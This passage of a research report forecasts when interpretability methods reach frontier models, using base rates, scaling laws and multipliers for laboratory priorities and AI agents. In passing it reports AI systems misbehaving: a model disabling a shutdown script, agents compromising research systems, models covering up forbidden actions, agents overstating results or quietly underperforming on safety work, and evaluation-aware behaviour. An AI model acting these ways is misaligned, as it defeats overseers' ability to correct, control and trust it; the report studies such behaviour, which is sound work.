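OmniLens reduces memory use and training time by scoring only part of the vocabulary during training. In a test on GPT-2 Small, scoring only the model's 256 most probable tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made training 1.59 times as fast. The error at the last layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. At the current rate of hardware improvement, a 1.59-fold gain in speed would take about 14 months. The memory saving may matter more, because a lens cannot be trained on hardware that lacks the memory for it.

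The lenses that need less computing are also less accurate in early layers. At the first layer of GPT-2 Small, they agreed with the full version about the most likely next token only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent at the last layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues write that earlier trained lenses had been trained on models with at most 20 billion parameters. They ran OmniLens on a model with 405 billion, but for only eight training steps. This shows that the software works at that size, but it is almost no evidence of how good the finished lenses would be.

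A simpler training task can also save compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using their natural language autoencoders as a starting point for activation oracles. Oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding text instead were often as good and took less compute to train, though too much of this training made some of them recite text instead of answering the question.

### Forecasting from small training runs

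A scaling law predicts a large model's performance from that of a series of smaller models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which trains models to be interpretable from the start. Their design adds a module, just before the output layer, that splits the model's prediction into contributions from human-readable concepts and a remainder. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

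They trained models of four types, with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of compute. They then fitted the usual formula for a model's loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The researchers fit the constants to small runs and use them to predict the loss of a large one. For Steerling-8B, an interpretable model with 8 billion parameters, the prediction was within 0.11 nats of the actual loss. Three of the four measures of interpretability were also close to their forecasts.

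An error of 0.11 nats means misjudging the probability of each token by about 12 per cent on average. An error this small shows that nothing went badly wrong, but small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute, as they did for sparse autoencoders.

Madsen and colleagues report that the module adds a small overhead that does not grow with model size. It makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's. The representations also became easier to interpret as the models grew. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

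If these results hold, they weaken the assumption that training an interpretable model from scratch must be prohibitively expensive. A company that builds an interpretable model alongside its flagship pays for two models, whereas adding the module to the flagship costs only about 1 per cent extra, plus the cost of labelling the data. The risk of changing the design of a very expensive product would then matter more than the added cost.

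A scaling law has an advantage over past lags because it uses evidence about the method itself, and a single new run can prove it wrong. But it has to stretch a long way to reach the frontier. Training Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens took about

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.35 × 10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10²² FLOP

A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 4,600 times larger, so the remaining gap in compute is wider than the whole range over which the researchers fitted their law. They also chose the measures of interpretability, and a model can score better on those measures without becoming easier to audit for deception.

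The scaling law estimates how well the method would work if somebody trained a frontier model with it, while the record of past lags estimates when somebody will try. Under the coding rule, even a poor first result counts as arrival, so a good scaling law brings the arrival date closer only if it leads a developer to pay for the run. This may have happened with sparse autoencoders, whose errors were predictable from small runs and which reached Claude 3 Sonnet in 17 months, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

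### Which past lags cost explains

Most of the earlier delays had little to do with the price of computing. Steering takes almost no compute, yet took 24 months. Activation patching took 39 months, although it needs a separate run for each component. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and 5,000 attention heads. Patching every head on a prompt of 100 tokens costs

2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 100 × 5,000 = 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

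which would take one H100 about three minutes at 40 per cent of top speed. Older chips would have been slower, but a company that could train such a model could easily afford the experiment. The slow part of circuit analysis was working out what the components did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training a natural language autoencoder may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but they had already run the method on Claude Opus 4.6, so it reached a frontier model with no recorded lag. A cost that would stop an academic group may not delay inventors at all if they work at a company with a large computing budget.

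Cost is more likely to have lengthened the lag for sparse autoencoders, since the large dictionaries took a great deal of compute. But the largest dictionary grew about 260-fold between October 2023 and May 2024, when chip performance per dollar was almost flat, because laboratories spent more. Laboratories may also have needed larger budgets before they could train cross-layer transcoders, because each feature needs separate weights for every later layer.

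Compute was a serious obstacle for influence functions for years. If hardware became 49 per cent more cost-effective each year, it would have improved about 13-fold between Koh and Liang's paper in March 2017 and the work of Grosse and colleagues in August 2023. That improvement is far too small to explain the move from models with 300 million parameters to one with 52 billion. Grosse and colleagues' approximation of the matrix H probably contributed much more to that increase.

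Computing costs clearly lengthened one of the ten lags and may have lengthened two or three others. Falling chip prices don't look like the main reason the wait ended in any of these cases. A forecaster has little reason to change the 46 per cent base rate for a method that needs less than about 1 per cent of the target model's training compute.

If a method needs a fixed number of FLOP that is more than a laboratory would devote to it now, the waiting-time formula can give a lower limit on its chance of arrival. Suppose a newly published method needs five times the compute a laboratory would devote to it. If the laboratory's compute grows sixfold a year, the barrier lasts ln 5 / ln 6 = 0.9 years, or 11 months, leaving 13 of the 24 months. Only 10 per cent of the methods with a toy stage had arrived by month 13, so the chance of arrival within 24 months is between 10 and 46 per cent. It is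 nearer the top of that range if researchers can do most of the remaining work on small models while they wait. If a method needs several times as much compute as the frontier model itself, cheaper chips are no reason to expect it earlier, and the forecast depends instead on how fast researchers are reducing that multiple.

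## How laboratory priorities, access and AI researchers change the estimate

Adding a steering vector to a model takes almost no computation, yet two years passed before anyone published results from doing this on a laboratory's commercial model. For much of that time, probably nobody with access to such a model was trying. More staff and wider access could shorten such delays, and more compute would help with methods that need large training runs. But a laboratory can lengthen the delays by giving its researchers other work.

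### Two changes of direction

Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. In hindsight, it felt that six months of this work had taught it little about whether the method would deliver what it had hoped. It learned far more from proxy tasks, measurable tests that stand in for a real safety goal. After poor results on such tasks, including detecting harmful requests, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

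Under the new approach, Nanda and colleagues want a stronger justification for projects on toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because findings there may be quirks that don't generalise. They leave these models out of their list of settings where they expect open-ended exploration to be productive. The team also aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no signs of progress, though it accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer. It still wants new methods, but prefers researchers to start from a problem that standard methods have failed to solve.

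Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its main project had been to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team moved towards work that should matter within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants its interpretability researchers to help find out why. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

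### What this means for methods at toy scale

An 18-month limit would have excluded most earlier methods. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 32.5 per cent of methods with a toy stage reached a frontier model within 18 months of publication, and a method's first result there usually comes before any effect on safety. A team that applied the limit in March 2020 would have excluded circuit analysis, which helped Anthropic's auditors explain Claude's false tool result six years later.

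The record for 2026 is consistent with a slowdown. Both methods that arrived that year, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, were Anthropic's own inventions and first appeared on Claude models. No method with a visible toy stage has arrived since December 2025, although four were waiting throughout those 12 months. A 46 per cent chance over 24 months corresponds to a rate of about 2.6 per cent a month, so 48 months of waiting should have produced about 1.2 arrivals. The chance of seeing none is

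e^(−48 × 0.026) ≈ 29 per cent

which is too high for the gap to count as much evidence.

The new priorities should help some methods. Google DeepMind's leading example of useful work comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against evaluation awareness raised the measured rate of misalignment from zero to roughly 8 per cent. If a toy-scale method seemed likely to produce a result like this, a laboratory would probably try it sooner than it would have in 2022.

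A forecaster should therefore ask whether a method has an early use, meaning a specific auditing or monitoring task on current models that it might improve within 18 months. A new way to detect when a model has classified its input as a likely test would qualify, but a method for proving how a small network adds numbers would not.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that nobody can plan breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, let alone chosen it for its effects within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, but they think too many researchers already do because they enjoy it. This argument is mostly about which methods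 will exist in 2035, so forecasters can set it aside for methods that are already published.

A laboratory can use a method before its critics are satisfied. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in an audit, although *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that they fail both as a route to understanding and as a practical tool, partly because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description.

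### Money and staff

Author lists give a rough idea of team sizes, though they can leave out staff who worked on other projects and include people who helped only briefly. The March 2025 paper by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 27 authors, and Google DeepMind's post has eight. Callum McDougall is on both lists. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, said the whole field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds over five years.

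Investors have also become more interested in interpretability. Goodfire, whose chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team, began with a $7 million seed round. Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg later reported that the company had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $209 million. Some of that money is for retraining models rather than explaining them.

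OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information reported in a second article that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons. A purchase would give Goodfire's researchers a frontier model to work on. It could also lead them to publish less, and the coding rule counts only published results.

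Fewer figures are available for compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives one. After agents compromised the company's research systems in July, most of the reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chip use, tested safety and security improvements. The figure covers less than three weeks, and the paper's account of this work doesn't mention interpretability.

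The same report suggests that slowing a frontier model does not automatically free compute for safety research. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and the chips allocated to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent the following week. Similar work on other models expanded, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

### Who can try a method on a frontier model

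Researchers inside a frontier laboratory can try a new method on its best models the week they invent it. Outsiders have to wait until the laboratory takes an interest in their method, or until an open-weight model is good enough to count as frontier. Model size is less of an obstacle than it was, since Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire have studied open models with trillions of parameters. If one of the five most capable models had open weights, any group that could afford to run it could end a method's lag by getting the method to work on that model.

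Being inside a laboratory helps mainly with methods that never have a visible toy stage, and the record shows no clear advantage once a method has one. The table gives the rates for the seven methods from the earlier checklist that had a toy stage.

| Inventors | Months waited | Arrivals | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one insider | 49 | 2 | 4.1% |
| Outsiders only | 211 | 4 | 1.9% |
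| Outsiders only, without influence functions | 94 | 4 | 4.3% |

The whole difference comes from influence functions, so a forecaster shouldn't raise the estimate for a toy-scale method just because one of its inventors works at a frontier laboratory.

Ideas can also move between the two groups quickly. Three months after publishing the Jacobian lens, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in its October 2026 update. The original averages over many positions in the sample texts, and some positions add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and learns weights that largely discard the bad clusters. Its better method of computing gradients comes from the R-lens, which appeared on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic released the code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model, so outsiders can build on the new version.

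Even a lab's own researchers may decide that examining a frontier model's internals is not worth the effort. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Applying interpretability methods to a model that large took substantial resources, so they started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they did not go on to examine its internals.

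Outsiders' access is beginning to widen. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Goodfire and three organisations that evaluate AI systems, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors work in a secure on-site environment under rules on publication. Because their task is evaluation, they may prefer proven tools to ones tested only on toy models, and the publication rules could delay the official end of a lag. The arrangement is also a pilot with only four groups. It gives forecasters reason to watch OpenAI more closely, but little reason to change their estimates yet.

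### What AI agents can already do

AI agents could shorten delays by doing some of the work of scaling a method from a small network to a large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

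| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users. A method needs such code before it can reach production, so agents will probably shorten the production lag less than the research lag.

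These rates don't translate directly into faster research. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but this ratio measures how long agents ran and is weak evidence of what they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps compute, to become the main bottlenecks.

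Agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Few university groups could pay that, so agents may help more with methods that a company has already adopted.

Plenty of interpretability work suits agents because it consists of short tasks with checkable results, such as labelling features or testing a guess about a neuron. Goodfire already uses agents for experiments on neurons. But adapting a method to a large model can also require a new idea, as it did for influence functions, and success on tasks that take a few hours is weak evidence that agents can come up with one. Agents may also overstate their results, so people would need to check an agent's claim that a method works on a frontier model.

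An agent could also do worse work on safety research than on other research and give no sign of it. A team that allows each idea two weeks might then drop a good method because the agent failed to make it work. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so such failures could be difficult to notice.

To turn this into a number, let a be the share of the work that agents can take over and w the share of the lag that consists of work, as opposed to waiting for somebody to take an interest. If the agents' share takes no time at all, the rate of arrival rises by a factor of

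1 / (1 − a × w)

With a = 0.35, the success rate on the longer tasks, and w = 0.5, which is a guess, the factor is 1.2. If agents did half as much on safety research, it would be 1.1. If their share doubled to 0.7 during the forecast period, it would be about 1.5. For a method like steering, where the work took days and the wait took two years, w is close to zero, so agents make almost no difference.

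### How much growth the base rate already includes

Staff, money and computing power all grew during the earlier methods' delays, so the base rate already includes part of the effect of that growth. One way to estimate how much is to split the ten toy-stage methods' combined 335 months of delay into the months before and after January 2024.

| Period | Months waited | Arrivals | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
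| Before January 2024 | 199 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Since January 2024 | 136 | 4 | 2.9% |

The rate nearly tripled. This comparison includes the time that unfinished methods have spent waiting, so it avoids the error that made recent lags look short. But even if the true rate were constant, there would be about a 19 per cent chance of at least four of the six arrivals falling in the later period. The later rate is also probably too high, because the list lacks many recent toy-scale methods. Adding ten missing methods that had each waited six months would lower it to 4/196, or 2.0 per cent.

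The 46 per cent forecast corresponds to 2.6 per cent a month, which is already close to the recent rate because every method that reached frontier models within 24 months of publication did so in 2024 or 2025. Raising the forecast to account for the growth of the past few years would count that growth twice. Any adjustment should reflect only how the next two years will differ from 2024 and 2025.

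### The multiplier

Multiplying a probability directly can give impossible answers. With a yearly chance of 20 per cent, a multiplier of six would give 120 per cent. It is safer to multiply the underlying rate. If p is the original chance of arrival over some period and m is the multiplier, the new chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A multiplier of two then turns a yearly chance of 20 per cent into 36 per cent.

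A factor of 1.1 seems reasonable for staff, money and compute, with a range from 1.0 to 1.3. Budgets are still rising quickly, but a shortage of compute did not delay most of the earlier methods. The range extends to 1.3 because OpenAI could become a second regular source of first results.

The factor for priorities depends mostly on Anthropic. Without its results, the chance of arrival within 24 months would be 11 per cent instead of 46. In terms of rates, the ratio is

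ln(1 − 0.11) / ln(1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.19

If Anthropic now tries a fraction q of the toy-scale methods it once would have, the factor is 0.19 + 0.81q. For methods without an early use, q might be 0.5, which gives a factor of about 0.6. Values of q from 0.2 to 0.9 give a range from 0.35 to 0.9. Methods with an early use should benefit from the extra attention to audits, but teams also try prompting and steering first, so a factor of 1.0 is a fair middle value, with a range from 0.8 to 1.3.

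| Factor | Method with an early use | Method without one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, money and compute | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3) | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3) |
| Laboratory priorities | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 0.6 (0.35 to 0.9) |
| AI agents | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Multiplier | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.5) | 0.8 (0.35 to 1.8) |

The bottom row multiplies the middle values together, then all the low values, then all the high ones. The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the ranges are wider than they need to be. Access has no row because the evidence doesn't support a factor other than 1. Applying the multipliers to the two base rates for methods with a toy stage gives these chances of arrival.

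| Method | Within 24 months of publication | In the next 24 months after a year at toy scale |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, before adjustment | 46% | 40% |
| With an early use | 55% (39 to 79%) | 49% (34 to 72%) |
| Without an early use | 39% (19 to 67%) | 34% (16 to 60%) |

These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the multiplier. The base rate, estimated from ten cases, has its own interval of about 12 to 80 per cent, so an adjustment of seven or nine points is small by comparison.

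The factor for priorities is the most likely to need revising, because it is only a guess that Anthropic will still try half of such methods. If Anthropic's papers over the next year apply several methods that have no early use and that outsiders first published on small networks, 0.6 will have been too low.

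## A worked forecast for three methods still at toy scale

The earlier table of lags listed three methods at toy scale without naming them. Method A is the weight-sparse transformer, a network trained to have very few connections. Method B is parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into simple pieces. Method C is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity. The forecasts are the chances, for each method, that somebody will publish at least a partial result on a model at or just below the frontier by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2030.

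None of the three seems to have reached that milestone by December 2026. In November, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described weight-sparse models as hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) wrote in *Weights Read and Write Features* that parameter decomposition remained difficult to scale to large models. The evidence is weakest for the local learning coefficient, where it is only that no such result is known. Laboratories don't publish everything they try, and an overlooked paper reporting such a result would settle that forecast.

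| Method | First published results | Age in months | Largest networks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | November 2025 | 13 | tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | January 2025 | 23 | 67 million parameters |
| Local learning coefficient | August 2023 | 40 | open models of at most 12 billion parameters |

The first date is a month earlier than the approximate one used before, which changes none of the Kaplan–Meier figures.

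### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, lowering the share they kept from 100% over the first half of training.

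The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, freezing everything else at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit uses nine connections to close a quoted string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark was single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

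Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to leave the outer list unclosed. This happened, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for their explanation than only fitting known behaviour would be.

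The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Part of the difference comes from hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on its dense-matrix circuits but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, and computations with scattered nonzero weights mostly can't run on the faster ones. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but conclude that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

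GPT-3 shows how large the penalty is. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which took

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

If the penalty stays the same at larger sizes, training a weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper figure is the compute used by the billion-dollar training run in the earlier cost example.

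Later work gives mixed evidence on how interpretable these models are. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, asked a language model to write a short rule for when each one mattered, and tested the rule on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from the model by Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 0.4 and 1.5 per cent in two ordinary models, so most of the weights still lack a simple explanation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that the main results replicated, but also gives evidence that the extracted circuits differ from what the full model computes.

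### Parameter decomposition

Unlike sparse autoencoders and transcoders, parameter decomposition divides up the weights that a network already has. In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an input x, the first piece computes v₁ᵀx, a number that measures how strongly x matches the pattern v₁. It then adds that multiple of a second pattern, u₁, to the output. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and W.

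Training also aims to make each piece simple, to have few pieces matter for any one input, and to keep the network's output unchanged when the others are removed. This last goal is the hardest to check, because the unneeded pieces can be removed in a huge number of combinations. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that changes the output most, to catch pieces that could wrongly seem unneeded in random trials.

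The first version, from January 2025, stored each component using as many numbers as the network has parameters, so one component of a 100-billion-parameter model would take up 100 billion numbers. In the newer version, a piece of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix takes up only 20,000 numbers.

This saving helped Bushnaq and colleagues decompose an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found attention computations spread over several heads, which methods that examine one head at a time tend to miss. Using what they had learned, they also edited by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

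Two other teams have tried the method on larger models, with poor results. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. For each piece, they gave a language model four texts that activated that piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left the original version of the method out of its circuit comparison because that version could not reproduce one matrix of GPT-2 Small accurately enough. Both teams were promoting rival methods and may have tuned this one less carefully, but they found the same weakness.

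Compute is probably a smaller problem. Suppose that each 10,000 by 10,000 matrix gets 40,000 pieces. The pieces then contain eight times as many numbers as the matrix. If training uses 2 billion tokens, as it did in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and passes over each token three times to try different removals (an assumption), decomposing the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost examples takes

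6 × 8 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 2.9 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.5 per cent of the compute used to train that model. A thorough search for damaging combinations might need 20 passes, which would raise the share to about 3 per cent. A frontier laboratory could afford either, if it expected the pieces to mean something.

### The local learning coefficient

The third method comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory measures how much freedom the parameters have around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

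V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many of the parameters can change without doing harm, so the network is effectively simpler than its parameter count suggests.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², b has no effect, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Dividing ε by 100 then divides the area by only 10, so λ is ½.

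Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. In August 2023, Lau and colleagues published an estimate that needs only the average loss close to the trained parameters:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained parameters)

Here n is the number of training examples. To get the average, researchers start from the trained network and take many small steps that combine gradient descent, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. With a million examples, n / ln n is about 72,400, so if the average loss nearby is 0.01 higher than the trained network's, λ is about 724.

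Researchers have mostly used the estimate to study training. When λ changes abruptly, the network may have acquired a new internal structure, even if its loss is falling smoothly. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used the estimate to divide the training of small transformers into stages.

The same year, Furman and Lau tested the estimate on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the exact answer, and found the estimate accurate. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found that the estimates were related to how far a model could be compressed.

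Running it on a frontier model would take little compute. Ten runs of 1,000 steps, with 32 texts of 1,000 tokens at each step, would process 320 million tokens. For the same 100-billion-parameter model, that takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or 0.003 per cent of its training compute. The difficulty is in trusting the answer and using it. The result depends on the size of the steps and the strength of the pull, and nobody knows the true λ of a large language model to check against. An outsider would also need the model's weights and a sample of its training data. Even a correct λ is a single number that says nothing specific about deception or any other behaviour an auditor wants to find. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* mentions singular learning theory only as something that "could" explain how models generalise.

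### From the base rate to a probability

The table gives each method's chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, which are 12, 24 and 48 months away. It lists the Kaplan–Meier estimate for a method of that age first, then the estimate from a constant rate of 6 arrivals in 335 months of waiting.

| Deadline | Weight-sparse transformers, given their age | Parameter decomposition, given its age | Constant rate, any age |
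|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| End of 2028 | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 70% | 60% | 58% |

The age-based figures are too erratic to use alone, and they are zero at every date for the local learning coefficient, which is already 40 months old. The forecast starts from the constant rate because it is smoother and works for all three methods.

Next come the six questions from the feature checklist.

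| Question | Weight-sparse transformers | Parameter decomposition | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | no | yes | yes |
| No big helper | yes | no | yes |
| Quick to read | no | no | yes |
| Size-proof | no | yes | yes |
| Usable output | no | no | no |
| Insider | yes | no | no |

Some answers are debatable. Parameter decomposition gets a yes for size because its assumptions still hold in large networks, though the results on Gemma suggest that its training procedure fails there. The answers for weight-sparse transformers are based on two facts: a researcher spent roughly a day on each circuit, and the authors work at OpenAI. Usable output is the only criterion that was given a numerical adjustment earlier. All three methods lack it, so the forecast for each drops by two percentage points.

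None of the methods has an early use in audits or monitoring, so the effort multiplier is 0.8, with a range from 0.35 to 1.8. For the end of 2028 the calculation is

35 − 2 = 33 per cent

1 − (1 − 0.33)^0.8 ≈ 27 per cent

The same steps give 14 per cent for the end of 2027 and 48 per cent for the end of 2030. So far, the procedure gives all three methods the same probabilities. But the methods differ in how many resources it would take to use them directly, and in whether a modified version is likely to arrive first.

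### The method or its descendants

A modified version of weight sparsity already runs on larger models. Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix of a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, without training a new model. They have done this for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and for all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 version predicted text about as well as a weight-sparse model with the same number of active weights, and it needed 20.6 million tokens of data, compared with 2.9 billion for the weight-sparse model.

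Gao and colleagues proposed another route, called a bridge, in which they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learn translations between their activations. They can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate that change into the ordinary one. In a four-layer model, altering how the sparse model represented the quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. For a frontier model, they suggest limiting the method to a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, to save compute.

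According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the researchers accept the downside of having to train a new model because doing so makes the circuits so clean. If that is right, a later version of the method that works on existing models would give them most of what they wanted.

Another option is to make the activations sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight neurons per layer fire on each token. According to their fitted formula, a model with eight active neurons per layer is as accurate as one with 64 if its layers are about 2.3 times as wide. That penalty is much smaller than a hundredfold, but it was estimated from very small models, and this approach also requires training from scratch.

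Parameter decomposition also has a newer variant, in which Cao and colleagues train each piece together with a feature of the model's activations and check it against the output of its own matrix instead of the whole network's. On Gemma-2-2B, their pieces scored 62 per cent on the odd-one-out test, against 20 per cent for the original method. They have also decomposed one matrix of Qwen-3-8B. But their variant drops a defining property of the original method, that the pieces must add up to the model's weights.

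Cao and colleagues argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. If so, parameter decomposition already reached Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, and there is no arrival date left to forecast. A forecaster can reasonably reject this argument, because a transcoder replaces the model's computation with a new one instead of dividing the original weights. But someone could use the argument to declare success early, so the forecast has to state in advance whether transcoders count.

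The 14, 27 and 48 per cent fit best when close descendants count. The base rate already allows some change between a method's first version and the one that arrived, as with steering. The chance for the original method is lower, and how much lower is a judgement:

- Parameter decomposition gets half, because its descendants already do better on larger models.
- The local learning coefficient gets four-fifths. It takes little compute, and tools that build on it would probably report it too.
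- Weight-sparse transformers get far less, because of their cost.

For this last method, arrival would mean that a frontier model itself had sparse weights. If a developer would accept such a model only if it needed no more than twice the usual compute, the compute penalty would have to shrink by a factor of 50 to 500.

| Deadline | Yearly fall needed from a 100-fold penalty | Yearly fall needed from a 1,000-fold penalty |
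|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 50-fold | 500-fold |
| End of 2028 | 7.1-fold | 22-fold |
| End of 2030 | 2.7-fold | 4.7-fold |

Cheaper chips don't change this ratio, so only better training methods or hardware designed for sparse networks would lower it enough. Reasonable guesses for the chance of a large enough fall are 1 per cent by the end of 2027, 3 per cent by 2028 and 10 per cent by 2030. Multiplying them by 14, 27 and 48 per cent gives the second row of the forecast.

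| What arrives | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three methods or a close descendant of it | 14% (6 to 28%) | 27% (13 to 51%) | 48% (25 to 77%) |
| Weight-sparse transformers themselves | 0.1% (under 0.5%) | 1% (0.3 to 2%) | 5% (2 to 14%) |
| Parameter decomposition itself | 7% (3 to 14%) | 14% (7 to 26%) | 24% (13 to 39%) |
| Local learning coefficient itself | 11% (5 to 22%) | 22% (10 to 41%) | 38% (20 to 62%) |

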